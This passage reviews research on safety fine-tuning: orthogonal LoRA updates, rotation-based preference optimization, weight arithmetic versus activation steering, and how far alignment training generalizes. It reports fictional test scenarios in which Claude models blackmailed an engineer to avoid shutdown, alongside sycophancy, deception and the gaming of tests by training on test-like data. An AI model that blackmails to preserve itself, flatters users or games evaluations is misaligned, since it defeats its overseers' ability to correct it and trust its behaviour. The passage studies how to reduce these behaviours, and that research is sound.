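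*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that in safety training, LoRA's updates were nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The paper attributes LoRA's small effect on other abilities to this separation. But two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the low similarity may need no special explanation.

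Forcing the separation can weaken the safety training. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), the researchers removed the part of a safety update that lay along the largest singular directions of the weights. Safety scores fell, and they had to enlarge the rest of the update to compensate. After this adjustment, the best version kept more reasoning ability and was safer than ordinary LoRA. (They call the method OrthoMerge-both, but it has nothing to do with the rotation-averaging OrthoMerge.)

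Some methods train a model's preferences with rotations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one people prefer, but it can overfit. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that changes in hyperspherical energy accompanied this overfitting. To keep the energy constant, its method, RoPO, only rotates the neurons and changes their lengths. The paper reports good alignment with human preferences using 0.0086% of the trainable parameters. A later version, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), builds the rotation from one global matrix and chains of Givens rotations. These results concern how well a model learns preferences, not whether preferences learned by rotation last longer under later fine-tuning.

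### Weight arithmetic against activation steering

A safety edit also has to work in situations unlike those its developer used to find it. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* compares edits to weights and activations on this point. The method builds on task arithmetic, which *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model with LoRA to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and another to show its opposite. They subtract one set of weights from the other and add a multiple k of the difference to the model they want to steer:

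```
v          =  W_trait - W_opposite
W_steered  =  W + k v
```

A negative k steers away from the trait. For comparison, they also steered activations by adding persona vectors, directions that represent character traits.

Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that were further from the training examples than the tests in earlier steering work. Weight arithmetic did better, particularly at changing the content of an answer and not only its tone. It also did better at correcting a model that had learned to agree with users from greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right. This correction was tested on problems in which the suggested answer was always wrong.

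The gap was just as clear for refusals. The researchers trained a model never to refuse GSM8K questions and then tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of extremely harmful requests. Weight arithmetic restored refusals on harmful test questions phrased like school mathematics, while activation steering did not. Mixing refusals into the training data also generalized surprisingly far, so a developer who controls the training may not need either kind of edit.

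Neither method in this comparison is orthogonal, since both are additive. The post's main tests include only one way of steering activations, and its check for side effects is narrow. In an informal test, a reader found that a variant of the method scored higher than a carefully written prompt but lower than eight methods that edit activations. The same reader predicted, without testing it, that weight differences from OFT would generalize better than those from LoRA.

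A rotation folded exactly into the weights generalizes no differently from the same rotation applied at runtime, so these results are not a reason to fold it in. Weight arithmetic probably does better because gradient descent has adjusted many matrices to produce the behaviour, whereas a persona vector comes from a simple difference between averages.

Another option is to steer during training. In preventative steering, researchers apply a steering vector while fine-tuning a model, so that it does not pick up an unwanted trait from the data, and remove the vector afterwards. The weight-arithmetic researchers did not test this, but they note that earlier work found it sometimes more effective than steering a finished model. That work added vectors. If training instead applied a rotation R to a layer's input x, the weights would learn to work on Rx. Removing R after training would change the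 input back to x, so the final model would need its own tests.

A developer can also use steering to generate training examples. Researchers working on weight arithmetic used a prompt for this step. They instructed a model to show a trait, recorded its answers, and trained on those answers without the instruction. The procedure would also work with a rotation applied while the model writes, in place of the prompt. Like training on the steered model's probabilities, it could reproduce edits that can't be folded exactly into the weights.

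### When alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used this kind of training to try to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test cases.

Their first attempt used about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the test. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated the answers with extra instructions to think about ethics and transparency, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers explained why the AI acted as it did, and the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed good behaviour, so the explanations seem to have caused the larger drop.

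Training on a much smaller data set, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, produced the same improvement. This set contained 3 million tokens, compared with roughly 85 million for the largest set of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broad audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like examples is risky because it raised the test score without a matching improvement on such audits, so the test can no longer be used to detect the underlying problem.

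In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they had first been trained on.

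Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

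Fixes for well-defined faults can work beyond the conditions they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten such faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a held-out test, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

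None of this work on alignment training tests whether orthogonal updates generalize better. Kutasov and colleagues varied the training data, and their results give no reason to expect an update to generalize just because it preserves lengths and angles. They do suggest a hard test for the developer's rotation, which is to run the rotated model on scenarios like the blackmail ones. The rotation's plane would typically come from two sets of chat prompts, one harmful and one harmless, while in those scenarios an AI acts on its own with tools and receives no harmful request. The test would show whether the rotation changes anything beyond refusals in chat.
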